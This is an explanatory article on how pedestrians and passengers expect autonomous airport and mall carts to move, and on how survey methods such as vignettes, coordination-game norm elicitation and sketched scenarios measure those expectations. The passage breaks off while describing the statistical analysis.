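# How people expect autonomous carts to move among pedestrians, and how those expectations are measured

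## What is an autonomous cart among pedestrians, and why is its expected behaviour unclear?

An autonomous cart is a small self-driving vehicle, slow by road standards, that carries people through places where other people walk. The usual model is the golf cart or buggy that already takes passengers through airports and large shopping malls, but without a driver. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) at the University of Waterloo in Canada surveyed people about how such a cart should behave. They described it as an electric vehicle with a top speed of 9.5 miles per hour (about 15 km/h). People walk at roughly 2.5 to 3 mph, so a cart at full speed moves three to four times as fast as the pedestrians around it.

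Vehicles dominate a road and pedestrians enter it at certain points, but in a terminal or a mall, vehicles enter a space filled with pedestrians. Golchoubian and colleagues call such a place an unstructured environment, meaning that no lane or sign separates vehicles from pedestrians and no official regulation governs how the vehicles should operate. Shared space is a similar outdoor setting. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (Wang, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a style of street design in which planners remove kerbs, markings, signs and signals so that everyone uses the same surface with equal rights.

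Some airports already run such carts. Incheon International Airport in South Korea operates autonomous vehicles that each carry up to four departing passengers on the third floor of Terminal 2. There are ten of them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Indoor Autonomous Shuttle 'Link' Navigates Airports*, an interview with the head of Wearable AI, which supplies their self-driving system. He said the main goal for the company's next indoor vehicle is to move smoothly through airport crowds, so this problem is evidently not solved. At Haneda Airport in Tokyo, passengers press a start button and ride from gate to gate, according to the airport's *Multi-seater self-driving mobility service (iino)*.

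In May 2023, the Japanese town of Eiheiji began running seven-seat electric carts with no operator aboard along about 2 km of walking trail, with one person remotely monitoring up to three carts (The Japan Times, 2023). The carts have a top speed of 12 km/h, according to a later article in The Japan Times (2023).

Similar vehicles differ from the cart in size, speed and load. A personal mobility vehicle is a powered vehicle for one person, such as an electric wheelchair. According to WHILL's *Autonomous Service*, the company's self-driving model is available at 26 airports and has a top speed of 2.2 mph, slightly below the 2.5 mph the company gives for human walking. A low-speed shuttle is more like a small bus. AASHTO's *Hawaii DOT Activates Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Program* reports that the shuttles on trial at Honolulu's airport hold 11 people, including an attendant, and reach 10 mph.

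A delivery robot carries goods, not people. According to a summary of Pennsylvania's rules by OTMA, a transportation association in Pittsburgh, a delivery robot may be up to 32 inches wide, 42 inches long and 72 inches tall, weigh up to 550 pounds empty and travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas. That speed is a legal maximum and does not show how fast the robots move when people are close. But a robot travelling faster than the crowd has to pass people repeatedly, whereas a self-driving wheelchair can move at the crowd's pace indefinitely.

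### How much danger is there?

The closest injury data come from golf carts with human drivers. *Golf cart-related injuries in the U.S* (Watson, Mehan and colleagues, 2008) estimated that American emergency departments treated 147,696 such injuries between 1990 and 2006. The yearly figure rose by 132%, from an estimated 5,770 to about 13,411, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's announcement of the study, *First National Study to Examine Golf Cart-Related Injuries* (2008). Falling from the cart was the most common cause, at 38.3%. Carts running people over accounted for 16.2% of injuries, which Golchoubian and colleagues highlight because better-controlled driving could prevent them. More recently, HealthDay (2025) reported an estimated 53,855 injuries among people under 22 from 2010 to 2023, about half of them from falls.

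All this is weak evidence about terminals. Of the injuries with a known location in the 1990–2006 data, 70.3% happened at sports facilities. The counts also don't account for how many carts were running or for how long, and carts were spreading to hospitals, airports and campuses during those years, so part of the rise may reflect more carts. Falls have more to do with seats, belts and cornering than with how a cart moves around pedestrians. Golchoubian and colleagues rightly call it an assumption that autonomous carts could be safer than human-driven ones. WHILL reports no injury claims in more than a million autonomous rides, but this is the manufacturer's own count, and its device moves more slowly than a person walks.

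Physical safety is the measured risk that the vehicle will injure someone, whereas perceived safety is how safe a person feels near it or on it. Kruse, Pandey and colleagues point out in *Human-Aware Robot Navigation*, a 2013 survey of the field, that a robot can frighten people while posing no danger, and that a motion that feels safe can end in a collision.

### Social navigation

Researchers use the term social navigation for moving among people in a way that respects their comfort and conventions as well as avoiding collisions. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, give it a mathematical form. Every walker and every robot picks a path τ that minimises

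c(τ) + λ · cˢ(τ, τ̃)

Here c is the private cost of the path, such as the time it takes. The social cost, cˢ, covers things like coming too close to somebody, and λ is the weight this walker or robot gives it. The symbol τ̃ is a prediction of where everyone else will go next. The path must not run into walls, or into anyone at their predicted position. Nobody knows the others' costs or weights, so everyone has to guess.

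Expectations therefore help determine what counts as a social cost, and they also shape guesses about who will move where. A cart can follow its programmed rules for politeness exactly and still cause trouble if the people near it expect it to take a different path.

Kruse and colleagues sort the aims of the field into three, and later work has largely kept their terms.

- **Comfort** is the absence of annoyance and stress for the people around the robot. A cart that keeps a fair distance from a standing family, and does not rush towards them before braking, serves comfort.
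- **Naturalness** is similarity to human beings in low-level patterns of movement. A smooth curve around an obstacle is natural in this sense; a jittery path with needless stops is not.
- **Sociability** is adherence to explicit cultural conventions. The standard example is keeping to the right in a corridor, in countries where people do that.

Naturalness is hard to apply to a cart. Kruse and colleagues caution that not every aspect of human movement suits a robot with different abilities, and a four-seat vehicle cannot sidestep or twist to squeeze past people. Sociability is harder still, because somebody has to know the convention. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, expand the three aims to eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (moving so that others can infer one's goal), politeness,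 social competency, understanding others, taking the initiative, and fitting the context. Under social competency, they note that without a norm, neither the left nor the right side performs better. The choice is purely a convention, and knowing the local one prevents conflicts. A cart cannot compute it from the geometry of a mall, because it depends on what the people there expect.

Three manoeuvres make up most encounters. *Passing* means going by a person coming the other way. In countries that drive on the right, both parties keep to their own right, so each has the other on the left. *Overtaking* means going by a person moving in the same direction, and the road rule in those countries is to do so on the left. *Yielding* means slowing down or stopping to let the other party go first. The sides swap in countries that drive on the left, such as Japan and Australia. In the Waterloo survey,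 "passing on the right" is the ordinary, correct way to meet someone, although American drivers often use "passing" to mean overtaking and so consider passing on the right a fault.

### Three readings of the same machine

A person who sees a driverless cart approaching in a terminal has no rule to look up and probably little experience with such carts. The cart could resemble at least three familiar things.

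An autonomous cart could be a **road vehicle**. It has wheels, seats and a motor, and most people apply traffic rules to such things. In a review of European driverless shuttle trials, Wang and colleagues report that pedestrians in the EasyMiles project expected the shuttles to behave like manually driven vehicles and suggested horns and indicators as signals.

The cart could be seen as **another walker**. It shares the floor with people, and much of the engineering for smaller robots starts from how people walk. Golchoubian and colleagues mention a robotic wheelchair whose navigation software learned to keep right by observing pedestrians. This reading seems most plausible at walking pace and less so at 9.5 mph. Golchoubian and colleagues similarly warn that a golf cart's size and speed may change what people expect of it.

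Or it could be a **machine that must always give way**. In CityMobil2, another of the European trials that Wang and colleagues review, pedestrians thought they had priority over the shuttles wherever there were no road markings. A terminal has no road markings, so people there might expect the same priority. But both trials took place in mixed road settings, near streets, so neither shows which of these two views people would take of a cart indoors.

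Laws on delivery robots offer a partial model by combining pedestrian status with a duty to yield. Florida's statute *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers*, published by the Florida House of Representatives, gives a delivery robot on a sidewalk the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it must yield to actual pedestrians. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1224. Operation requirements* also applies the pedestrian rules and requires the robot to yield to all other traffic, including pedestrians. It is doubtful how far this approach carries over to carts, because a cart that waits delays its passengers and not just a parcel, and some of them may be riding because they cannot walk far and have a flight to catch.

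### One corridor

A woman with a suitcase is walking down the middle of a terminal corridor 5 metres wide, in a country that drives on the right. A cart 1.2 metres wide comes up behind her at 9.5 mph. It has room to pass on either side of her, with about half a metre to spare on each side of the cart. A man is walking towards them along his own right-hand wall, which is on the cart's left, so for the next few seconds only the right-hand gap is empty. If the woman is walking at 2.5 mph, the cart closes a distance of 15 metres in just under five seconds.

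If the cart is a road vehicle, it slows down behind the woman and keeps right while the man goes by. Then it signals, overtakes her on the left and returns to the right. She is expected to keep going straight or move a little to the right, as slower traffic does.

A walker in a hurry would instead take the right-hand gap because it is free now, perhaps saying "excuse me", and trust the woman to shift half a step if she notices. Few people on foot would wait for the left side to clear just because cars overtake there. A cart programmed to move like a walker passes her on the right without stopping.

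If the cart must always give way, it does not overtake the woman ahead unless she chooses to move aside. It slows to her pace and follows her. Travelling 100 metres of corridor then takes about 90 seconds, compared with 24 at the cart's full speed, so the passengers get to sit but save no time over walking.

In right-hand countries, a cart meeting a pedestrian head-on would keep right whether it behaved like a road vehicle or like a pedestrian, since people there tend to keep right on foot as well. The two behaviours can be told apart only when the cart overtakes someone or crosses their path. An experiment made up only of head-on meetings could therefore find that people want the cart to keep right without showing whether they think of it as a car or as a pedestrian.

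Problems arise when the woman and the cart's programmers have chosen differently. If she hears a motor, thinks of traffic and steps to the right so the cart can overtake on the left, but the cart is following the walker's logic, she has stepped into its path. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe a milder version that roboticists often see, called the "reciprocal dance". The robot fails to predict a person's movement and moves in a way that surprises her, she reacts unpredictably, and the two briefly shift back and forth. This is only embarrassing between two people, but a loaded cart moving at several times walking speed leaves less time to sort it out.

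Always giving way is cautious in an empty corridor, but in a crowd it can leave the cart stuck. If the software makes no allowance for people adjusting to the cart, its uncertainty about where they will all go can grow until no path seems free of collisions, and the cart stops. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. One remedy that Mavrogiannis and colleagues cite is to have the robot count on human cooperation, but the three readings differ on whether a cart may do that. A walker can count on people to make a little room, and so can a driver on a road, within limits, but a machine that must always give way cannot.

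People may also mix the readings. Someone might want the cart to keep right like a car when it meets her, follow patiently like a pedestrian when she is in front, and stop completely for a child. Wang and colleagues note that some researchers already treat future autonomous vehicles as a hybrid of conventional car and mobile robot. If pedestrians do the same, asking them in general terms whether a cart should "follow traffic rules" would be misleading, so researchers would have to ask about one encounter at a time.

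## What would make an expectation about the cart a social norm?

Even a question about a single encounter can get an ambiguous answer. A woman who says that a cart coming up behind her "should wait" may mean that she would like it to wait, that she would wait if she were driving it, or that she predicts it will wait. She may also mean that waiting is the right thing for it to do, or that other people think so. Any of these can be true without the others, and only some of them bear on whether a social norm exists.

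### One encounter, five questions

Suppose researchers tell 100 people in a country that drives on the right: "You are walking down the middle of an airport corridor. A cart is coming up behind you, and there is room on both sides." They then ask one question for each meaning. The percentages below are made up, but a pattern like this is plausible.

| What the answer expresses | Question | Follow at your pace | Overtake on the left | Overtake on the right |
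| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What I would like | What would you like the cart to do? | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| What I would do | If you were driving the cart, what would you do? | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| What I predict | What do you think the cart will do? | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| What I think it ought to do | What is the right thing for the cart to do? | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| What I believe others think it ought to do | What do most people in the terminal think is the right thing for the cart to do? | 65% | 30% | 5% |

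Most of these people would rather the cart stayed behind them when they are walking, but most would overtake if they were driving it. They predict that the cart will follow, perhaps because they assume its makers programmed it to be cautious, yet 65% think the right thing is to overtake on the left. Whether a company built a cart that follows or one that overtakes would therefore depend on whether it asked only what people would like or only what they think is right.

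The last two rows also conflict. Most respondents approve of overtaking on the left, yet most believe that others want the cart to wait. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly think that their private view is unusual. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the example of women who dislike wearing a veil. They may see every other woman wearing one, infer that the others do so out of conviction, and keep wearing theirs. In a terminal, the same mistake could keep a cart moving slowly behind people who would be happy to let it pass.

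"What I would do" can also refer to the pedestrian's own movement: when you hear the cart, would you step left, step right or keep going? Researchers need to ask this separately, because a cart can take the path everyone approves of and still hit someone who steps the wrong way.

These kinds of answers do differ in practice. In *Hand Hygiene Social Norms Among Healthcare Workers During Early COVID-19*, a global survey, 89.9% of respondents agreed that they should always clean their hands before touching a patient. On average, they thought about nine in ten health workers in their area held the same view, but only about seven in ten did it.

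People also seem able to distinguish other people's wants from norms. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed 200 Americans short illustrated stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on a restaurant table while someone else watches. Participants became less confident that there was a norm of returning trays when the diner left the tray, and more confident again if the onlooker objected.

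Tan and Ong then compared statistical models of these judgments. In a similar story about littering, a model with only desires correlated with the answers at 0.77, a model with only norms at 0.46, and models with both at 0.83 to 0.93. The models' fits differed less for the tray story, where the desires-only model did as well as one of the combined models. If people reason about carts in the same way, they would learn something about the norm from seeing a bystander scold a cart's attendant that they would not learn from the cart's path alone.

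### Bicchieri's definition

Bicchieri defines a social norm by the beliefs and preferences of the people who could follow it. Let R be a rule of behaviour, S a type of situation in which people's interests partly conflict, and P a population. R is a social norm in P if enough of the people in P meet two conditions.

1. Each of them knows that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
2. Each of them prefers to conform to R in those situations, provided that
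   - they believe that enough of P conforms to R (*empirical expectations*), and
   - they believe that enough of P expects them to conform, and may reward or punish them accordingly (*normative expectations*).

Some people will conform only if they might be punished for not conforming, while others need only believe that the expectation is legitimate. The population follows the norm if enough of these people think their conditions for conforming are met and therefore prefer to conform, so a norm can exist even when no one is currently following it.

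For a social norm to exist, people's preference to conform must be conditional, meaning they would stop wanting to conform if they learned that others didn't conform or didn't expect them to. A man who wants carts to stay two metres away from him, whatever anyone else does or thinks, has an unconditional preference. Even if everyone in the terminal has this preference, it is not a social norm.

None of the five questions tests this. In *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014) recommend short descriptions of a situation, called vignettes, as a practical substitute for laboratory experiments. A vignette about carts could tell half the respondents that drivers at this airport usually wait behind pedestrians and that people there think they should. The other half would read the opposite. If both groups gave the same answer about how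 they would drive, their preference would not depend on what others do or think drivers should do, and waiting would not be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang also sort beliefs by whether they concern other people and whether they concern what someone ought to do. A pedestrian's belief about what the cart ought to do is a personal normative belief, and their belief about what others think it ought to do is a normative expectation. A prediction about what the cart will do is harder to classify, because empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people do and a cart is not a person. Predicting that it will stop is more like predicting that a lift door will reopen.

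A cart cannot follow a norm as Bicchieri defines one, because it has no beliefs about what others expect of it. The company that programs the cart can follow one, and so can an attendant or a pedestrian deciding whether to make room. "Carts should wait behind pedestrians" is therefore best understood as a possible norm for the people who decide how carts move.

Those people would also need empirical expectations, which Bicchieri says come from seeing others conform over a long period. Few people have watched driverless carts for long. She says that people in a new situation look for a familiar one that resembles it and apply the rule that seems normal there, usually without deliberating. If so, surveys conducted before carts become common will largely measure rules borrowed from roads, walking or other machines, and the answers may change as people gain experience with carts. People may not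 know what they expect of a cart until it does something different, since Bicchieri thinks people often become aware of the beliefs behind a norm only when someone violates them.

Researchers need to ask people about norms because watching them walk isn't enough. Many norms forbid things, such as staring at a person you pass, and when people obey them there is nothing to see. Software trained on recordings of a terminal might detect that nobody walks between two people who are talking, but the recordings alone could not show whether people think cutting between them is rude or just find it easier to go around.

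### Keeping right and giving way

Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang give driving on the right as an example of a convention that is not a social norm. Drivers keep right because they don't want to crash, and they would do so even if nobody thought they ought to. Once everyone knows which side to use, it is in everyone's interest to use it.

Social norms matter where interests conflict. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, illustrates the difference with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish although both would do better by cooperating. Put into a crowded corridor, where two people can each make room or push on, her rankings look like this for either of them:

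| What happens | My ranking without a norm | My ranking with a norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We both make room | Second | Best |
| I push on and you make room | Best | Third |
| I make room and you push on | Worst | Worst |
| We both push on | Third | Second |

Without a norm, each of us does better by pushing on, whatever the other does. We therefore both push on and end up with our third choice, although we would both prefer that we both made room. With a norm, disapproval makes it less attractive to push past someone who has made room, so each of us now does best by doing what the other does. Both making room and both pushing on are then stable outcomes, and what we expect of each other decides which one we get.

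Keeping right when a cart meets someone head-on therefore looks like a convention. Waiting behind a slow walker is more likely to be a norm, because it delays the passengers to spare the walker some discomfort. But the boundary between conventions and norms is not sharp. Bicchieri notes that two people who share a signalling code may start penalising even innocent mistakes if departing from the code hurts one of them more than the other. A loaded cart on the wrong side of a corridor endangers the pedestrian more than the passengers, so people could well come to condemn its operator for breaking what began as a convention.

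The word "should" can express either prudence or obligation. Bicchieri counts only beliefs about obligation as normative expectations, which excludes a prudential "ought" such as "you ought to keep right if you don't want a collision". If 95% of respondents say that a cart should keep right, they may all mean it prudentially. The Waterloo survey has "social norms" in its title, but agreement among its respondents would not by itself establish a norm in Bicchieri's stricter sense.

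Asking about sanctions helps to show whether an expectation is a social norm. In *Nurses' Attitudes and Clinical Judgment on Skin Disinfection Before Subcutaneous Injection*, nurses rated whether colleagues would probably notice and reprimand them for skipping disinfection. An equivalent question for a cart might be: "If the cart squeezed past you, would other people in the terminal think you were right to complain?"

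### Paying people to guess the common view

Beliefs about what others think are hard to measure because respondents may repeat their own opinion or give the answer that makes them look good. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber designed a method to avoid these problems and tested it on choices about sharing money in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). For a cart, it would work as follows.

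1. The researchers describe an encounter and list everything the cart could do.
2. Each participant rates every action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate.
3. The participants know that the researchers will pick an action at random and pay a bonus to anyone whose rating of it matches the most common rating.
4. The researchers convert the four ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and average them for each action.

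Suppose 100 people rate "overtake on the right, very close". Fifty choose very inappropriate, 30 somewhat inappropriate, 15 somewhat appropriate and 5 very appropriate. The average is −0.5, and if the researchers draw this action, the fifty who chose "very inappropriate" get the bonus. A participant who personally sees nothing wrong with the action still earns more by choosing "very inappropriate" if she correctly guesses that it will be the most common answer. The task is therefore a coordination game, and participants can use a shared norm to predict what others will choose.

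The ratings can predict behaviour. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) describes how Krupka and Weber compared two versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a passive recipient. In the standard version, the decider starts with all $10 and can give some away. In the other, the two start with equal shares and the decider can give, take or do nothing. Participants rated taking money as far less appropriate than failing to give it, and deciders were more generous in the second version, where keeping more than half meant taking.

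People might likewise rate a drawing of a cart moving into a walker's space worse than a drawing of a cart failing to leave that space, even if both carts end up equally close to the walker.

The procedure measures only the normative expectations in Bicchieri's definition, leaving out what people predict others will do and whether their own preference depends on it. Researchers also can't pay for accurate reports of personal beliefs, as Capraro and Perc point out. They argue that personal beliefs about right and wrong explain anonymous choices better than beliefs about others' approval do. Their evidence includes an experiment in which advice about what others approve of made the people deciding more generous only when their choices were public. An airport corridor is public, so other people's approval may matter more there than in an anonymous experiment.

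A more serious problem arises where no norm exists yet. People who want the bonus will look for any answer that others are likely to pick, and for a vehicle the obvious answer is the traffic rule. They might converge on "overtake on the left" even if hardly any of them think road rules apply in a terminal, and their high agreement would look like a norm.

Asking one group for its beliefs and another to guess them would help to expose pluralistic ignorance. *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms* reports a trust experiment that did this. Researchers asked one group whether they felt entitled to a certain action from their partners, then rewarded the partners for accurately guessing what percentage did. For carts, researchers could ask pedestrians what a cart ought to do and pay passengers to guess their answers. Any pluralistic ignorance would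 show up as a gap between the answers and the guesses.

Pedestrians and passengers may give similar ratings even though their interests differ. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) used the Krupka-Weber procedure to elicit norms from deciders, recipients and uninvolved third parties in a dictator game, and found that the norms did not depend on the role. But sharing money is a familiar situation, and pedestrians and passengers may agree less about a machine that most of them have never encountered.

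### Do norms among people carry over to machines?

People may forgive machines for things they would resent in a person. Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021), in *Making Appearances*, tested this with 85 participants, mostly recruited at the University of Amsterdam. Each participant stood at a "Where's Waldo" poster and looked for five figures, two of which the researchers had secretly removed so that nobody would finish early. After a minute, either a person or a robot about 140 cm tall approached from the right at 0.4 or 1.0 metres per second and tried to come closer than 45 cm, a distance people normally reserve for people they are close to.

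Two coders watched the videos and scored negative emotional responses, positive emotional responses and physical avoidance, each from 1 to 5. The totals averaged 11.26 for a human intruder and 9.71 for the robot, a statistically significant difference. Speed had no significant effect. Joosse and colleagues suggest that people may be more lenient towards a robot because they assume it doesn't know the conventions, much as parents forgive a small child's rudeness.

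The result has another possible explanation. The total includes smiles and leaning towards the intruder as well as signs of annoyance, and participants showed more of all of these with a person than with the robot. They may have reacted more to a human being in general. Physical avoidance did not differ, so there is no sign that people gave the robot less room.

Joosse and colleagues raise other doubts about their own experiment. Participants could hear the robot's motors in the otherwise silent room, while the human intruders wore flat shoes and could surprise them. The robot was also shorter than the human intruders. The researchers calculated that the experiment needed 136 participants. They now call the conclusions of their earlier published analysis of the same data premature.

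This is weak evidence that people would be lenient towards a cart. At its top speed of 9.5 mph, the cart in the Waterloo survey would move more than four times as fast as the robot did in its faster approach. The people in Amsterdam also had no reason to think the robot was gaining anything at their expense, whereas a cart squeezing past a pedestrian saves its passengers time.

A study of language models, AI systems that generate text, comes closer to that situation because the machine acts for somebody. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) ran the Krupka-Weber procedure on representative samples from Britain and the United States, totalling 2,658 people. In the British experiment, 1,153 participants rated the eleven ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. Half rated divisions made by a person, and the other half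 rated divisions made by a language model on a person's behalf. Participants earned £0.50 if their answer for a randomly chosen division matched the most common one.

Both groups rated an equal split highest, so the norm was apparently the same for the model as for a person. But participants rated eight of the eleven divisions as less appropriate when the model made them than when a person did, including every division that favoured the model's side. The largest gap was 0.21 on the scale from −1 to 1, for giving away £4. There was no significant difference for giving £8 or more.

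The American experiment used the ultimatum game, in which the second player can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. The 1,505 participants rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer. Overall, they rated rejection no less appropriate when a language model did it for someone than when a person did. When the model had made the offer, their ratings for rejecting generous offers of $6 or more were 0.12 to 0.17 higher. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people also dislike a machine being unfair to the person it represents.

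One weakness is that the instructions mixed two of the five questions. Participants were told to answer truthfully from their own opinions, but were also offered money for matching the most common answer. The ratings may therefore combine personal beliefs with beliefs about others. This applied equally to the human and machine versions, so it doesn't readily explain the gap between them, but it leaves unclear whether the gap is in personal beliefs, beliefs about others, or both.

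The two studies suggest different answers, and they measured different things. Joosse and colleagues filmed reactions to a robot that came too close, while Niszczota and Antoniou collected judgments about money. A driverless cart resembles both machines, since it moves through people's personal space and acts on behalf of its passengers. If the money results carry over, people would want a driverless cart to behave like a cart with a driver, but would object more when it favoured its passengers over pedestrians. They might also object to a cart that gives way so often that its passengers miss their flights. Both predictions are speculative because neither study involved a vehicle.

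Researchers could test whether the norms for a cart depend on it having a driver by giving two randomly assigned groups the same drawing of a cart behind a walker and the same list of manoeuvres to rate. One group would read that a person is driving and the other that nobody is, and participants in both would earn a bonus for matching the most common rating in their own group. Niszczota and Antoniou calculated that they needed about 550 people per group to detect a small difference across eleven divisions. Testing three or four manoeuvres would involve fewer comparisons and so require a somewhat smaller sample. The researchers would also have to ask participants how often they had seen such carts, because many travellers already know airport carts with human drivers, and a difference between the groups could reflect that experience as well as the absence of a driver.

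## How does a survey with sketched scenarios work?

With drawings, researchers can ask many people about the same encounter without the time and expense of staging it for each person. They can also ask about encounters too dangerous to stage, such as a cart driving toward a child. Golchoubian and colleagues also used drawings because the COVID-19 pandemic kept them from running sessions with a real golf cart. They sketched nine encounters from above and asked people online to judge several things the cart might do in each. They wanted the answers to guide the design of navigation software, and Golchoubian (2024), in *Human-aware Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Pedestrian-rich Unstructured Environments*, later built some of those answers into such software.

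Participants first gave their age, gender and country. The survey then randomly assigned each of them the role of a pedestrian near the cart or a passenger on it, which they kept throughout. An instruction page described the cart and showed photographs of real golf carts indoors. Before seeing any drawing of a cart, participants said which side they preferred when passing or overtaking another person on foot. They then went through the nine scenarios.

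| No. | Drawing | Choices offered | Type of answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cart behind one walker, free space on both sides | Overtake on the left; overtake on the right; follow | Safety ratings |
| 2 | Cart and one walker meeting head-on, free space on both sides | Pass on the left; pass on the right; wait for the walker to clear the path | Safety ratings |
| 3 | Cart behind walker A; B and C coming the other way on A's left; pylons on A's right | *Pedestrians:* move right; move left; keep straight until the cart can overtake; pay no attention; other. *Passengers:* A clears the path; B and C clear the path; cart follows A until it can overtake; other | Choose all that apply |
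| 4 | Cart in a corridor where everyone walks the same way | Keep left; keep right; go through the middle; no preference; other | Choose all that apply |
| 5 | Cart stuck behind a crowd walking the same way | Follow the crowd; request a way through | Safety ratings and six statements |
| 6 | Cart and walker on paths that cross at a right angle | Stop; slow down; swerve at the same speed; carry on without slowing; signal with light and sound, then go first | Safety ratings |
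| 7 | Cart entering a corridor with two groups walking in opposite directions | Follow the group going the same way; open a passage in the middle, on the left or on the right; other | Choose all that apply |
| 8 | Cart turning right at a junction, towards a walker | Turn without a signal; flash lights; project the path onto the floor | Safety ratings |
| 9 | Child roaming about in front of the cart | Stop until the child is safe; slow down and steer around the child | Safety and intelligence ratings |

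At the end, participants described their general concerns about such carts, how they thought the carts should deal with children, and which direction of approach would worry them most.

### Ratings and ticks

In six of the scenarios, participants rated each behaviour on the perceived-safety part of the Godspeed questionnaire, a widely used set of scales for judging robots. This part has three pairs of words: anxious/relaxed, agitated/calm and quiescent/surprised. The researchers reversed the third score, because "surprised" is at the high end of its pair but suggests that a person feels less safe, and then averaged all three. On a scale from 1 to 5, if someone answers 4 for relaxed, 4 for calm and 2 for surprised, the 2 becomes a 4 and the average is 4.

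In scenarios 3, 4 and 7, participants instead ticked all the options they preferred and explained their choices in writing. Golchoubian and colleagues used this format because they wanted answers that were specific to each situation and focused on norms.

Safety ratings measure how safe a behaviour makes people feel, while ticks record which behaviours they prefer, so one can't be inferred from the other. A passenger could feel safe while the cart crawls behind a slow walker and still want it to overtake.

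Scenario 5 comes closest to separating the different meanings of "should" and "expect". Participants rated safety and how far they agreed with six statements about each behaviour, including "I think this behaviour is appropriate", which is about what the cart ought to do, and "I would not have expected this behaviour", which is about what people predict. The other scenarios don't separate the two, and participants weren't asked in any of the nine what other people would think. The survey therefore can't measure normative expectations, which Bicchieri's definition of a social norm requires.

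### Who took part

Golchoubian and colleagues recruited 131 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They accepted only workers in the United States and Canada who had completed at least 50 tasks and had at least 95% of their work approved. Fifteen failed a question that checked whether they were paying attention, which left 66 men, 49 women and one person of unknown gender. These 116 participants were aged 18 to 74.

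The survey took 24 minutes on average and paid $2, or about $5 an hour. Each participant gave 54 safety ratings (18 behaviours with three word pairs each), responded to the six statements about both behaviours in scenario 5, rated the cart's intelligence in scenario 9 and wrote explanations for three more scenarios. That is a lot of repetitive work for the pay, and an attention check catches only the most careless participants.

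The survey used a convenience sample, so its percentages don't describe Americans or Canadians in general. It is better suited to comparing behaviours, or to comparing the two roles, since participants were assigned a role at random.

### Why everyone rated every behaviour but played only one role

A comparison is *between participants* when different people see different conditions, and *within participants* when the same people see all of them. In the Waterloo survey, role varied between participants and behaviour varied within participants.

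Suppose Ana is relaxed around machines and Ben is nervous. In scenario 6, Ana rates stopping at 4.5 and swerving at 3.5, while Ben rates them at 3 and 2. Both find stopping safer by one point. But if Ana had rated only swerving and Ben only stopping, swerving would have seemed safer, 3.5 to 3. Random assignment evens out such differences between people only if there are enough participants. In simulations reported in *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025), a between-participant experiment needed up to four times as many people as a within-participant one to detect a small effect equally reliably.

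The drawback is that people judge each option by comparing it with the others. List describes an experiment by Uri Gneezy in which participants judged a car salesman who lied about a car's condition, costing the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of the people who read only about the $250 lie, 36% called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who read about both. Similarly, a swerve may seem worse to someone who has just rated a complete stop. A pedestrian in a terminal sees a cart do only one of these, so the survey may exaggerate how differently people would feel about a swerve and a stop.

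The order of the behaviours and scenarios can also affect people's answers, because people tire, learn and compare as they go. Researchers can deal with this by varying the order across participants. Five behaviours have 120 possible orders, but five orders are enough to put each behaviour in each position once, an arrangement called a Latin square. Golchoubian and colleagues do not report varying either order. If everyone saw the behaviours in the same order, part of a difference between two of them could come from their positions.

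The researchers also don't say why they kept each person in one role, but there are good reasons for it. Someone who has just answered as a passenger knows how waiting affects the people on the cart, and might be more patient when answering as a pedestrian. They could also guess that the researchers were comparing the roles. And answering everything twice would have taken most of an hour.

This makes the comparison of roles the weaker one. With about 58 people in each role, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in ratings only if the difference was at least about half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect. A smaller difference between pedestrians and passengers could still exist where the survey finds no significant one.

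Fox, Timmons and Lunn (2026) used a different design for the Irish survey they report in *Perceptions of safety, fairness and risk in road spaces*. They showed 1,600 people pictures of six places that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers share, such as a pedestrian crossing and a roundabout. Each place had an ordinary version and three altered ones. Each participant saw only one version of each place, chosen at random, so nobody could compare, for example, a crossing with a parked car beside it and the same crossing without the car. Fox and colleagues also randomised the order of the places.

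The Waterloo sample was too small for that design. If each person had rated only one of the five behaviours in scenario 6, each behaviour would have had about 12 raters in each role. Having everyone rate every behaviour was sensible for a small exploratory survey, provided the order varied.

Fox and colleagues instead had participants answer as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers, depending on the place and on how they themselves travelled. This draws on real experience, but cyclists may differ from drivers in many other ways, such as age or caution. Assigning roles at random avoids this problem but relies on participants' imagination. Golchoubian and colleagues doubt whether the view from above in their sketches put participants properly into their roles. Participants who see a drawing of a cart coming up behind a walker also know the cart is there, which a real walker might not.

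### Turning the answers into results

**Ratings.** The researchers analysed the safety ratings with linear mixed-effects models. In its simplest form, such a model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = a + b(behaviour) + c(role) + u(person) + e

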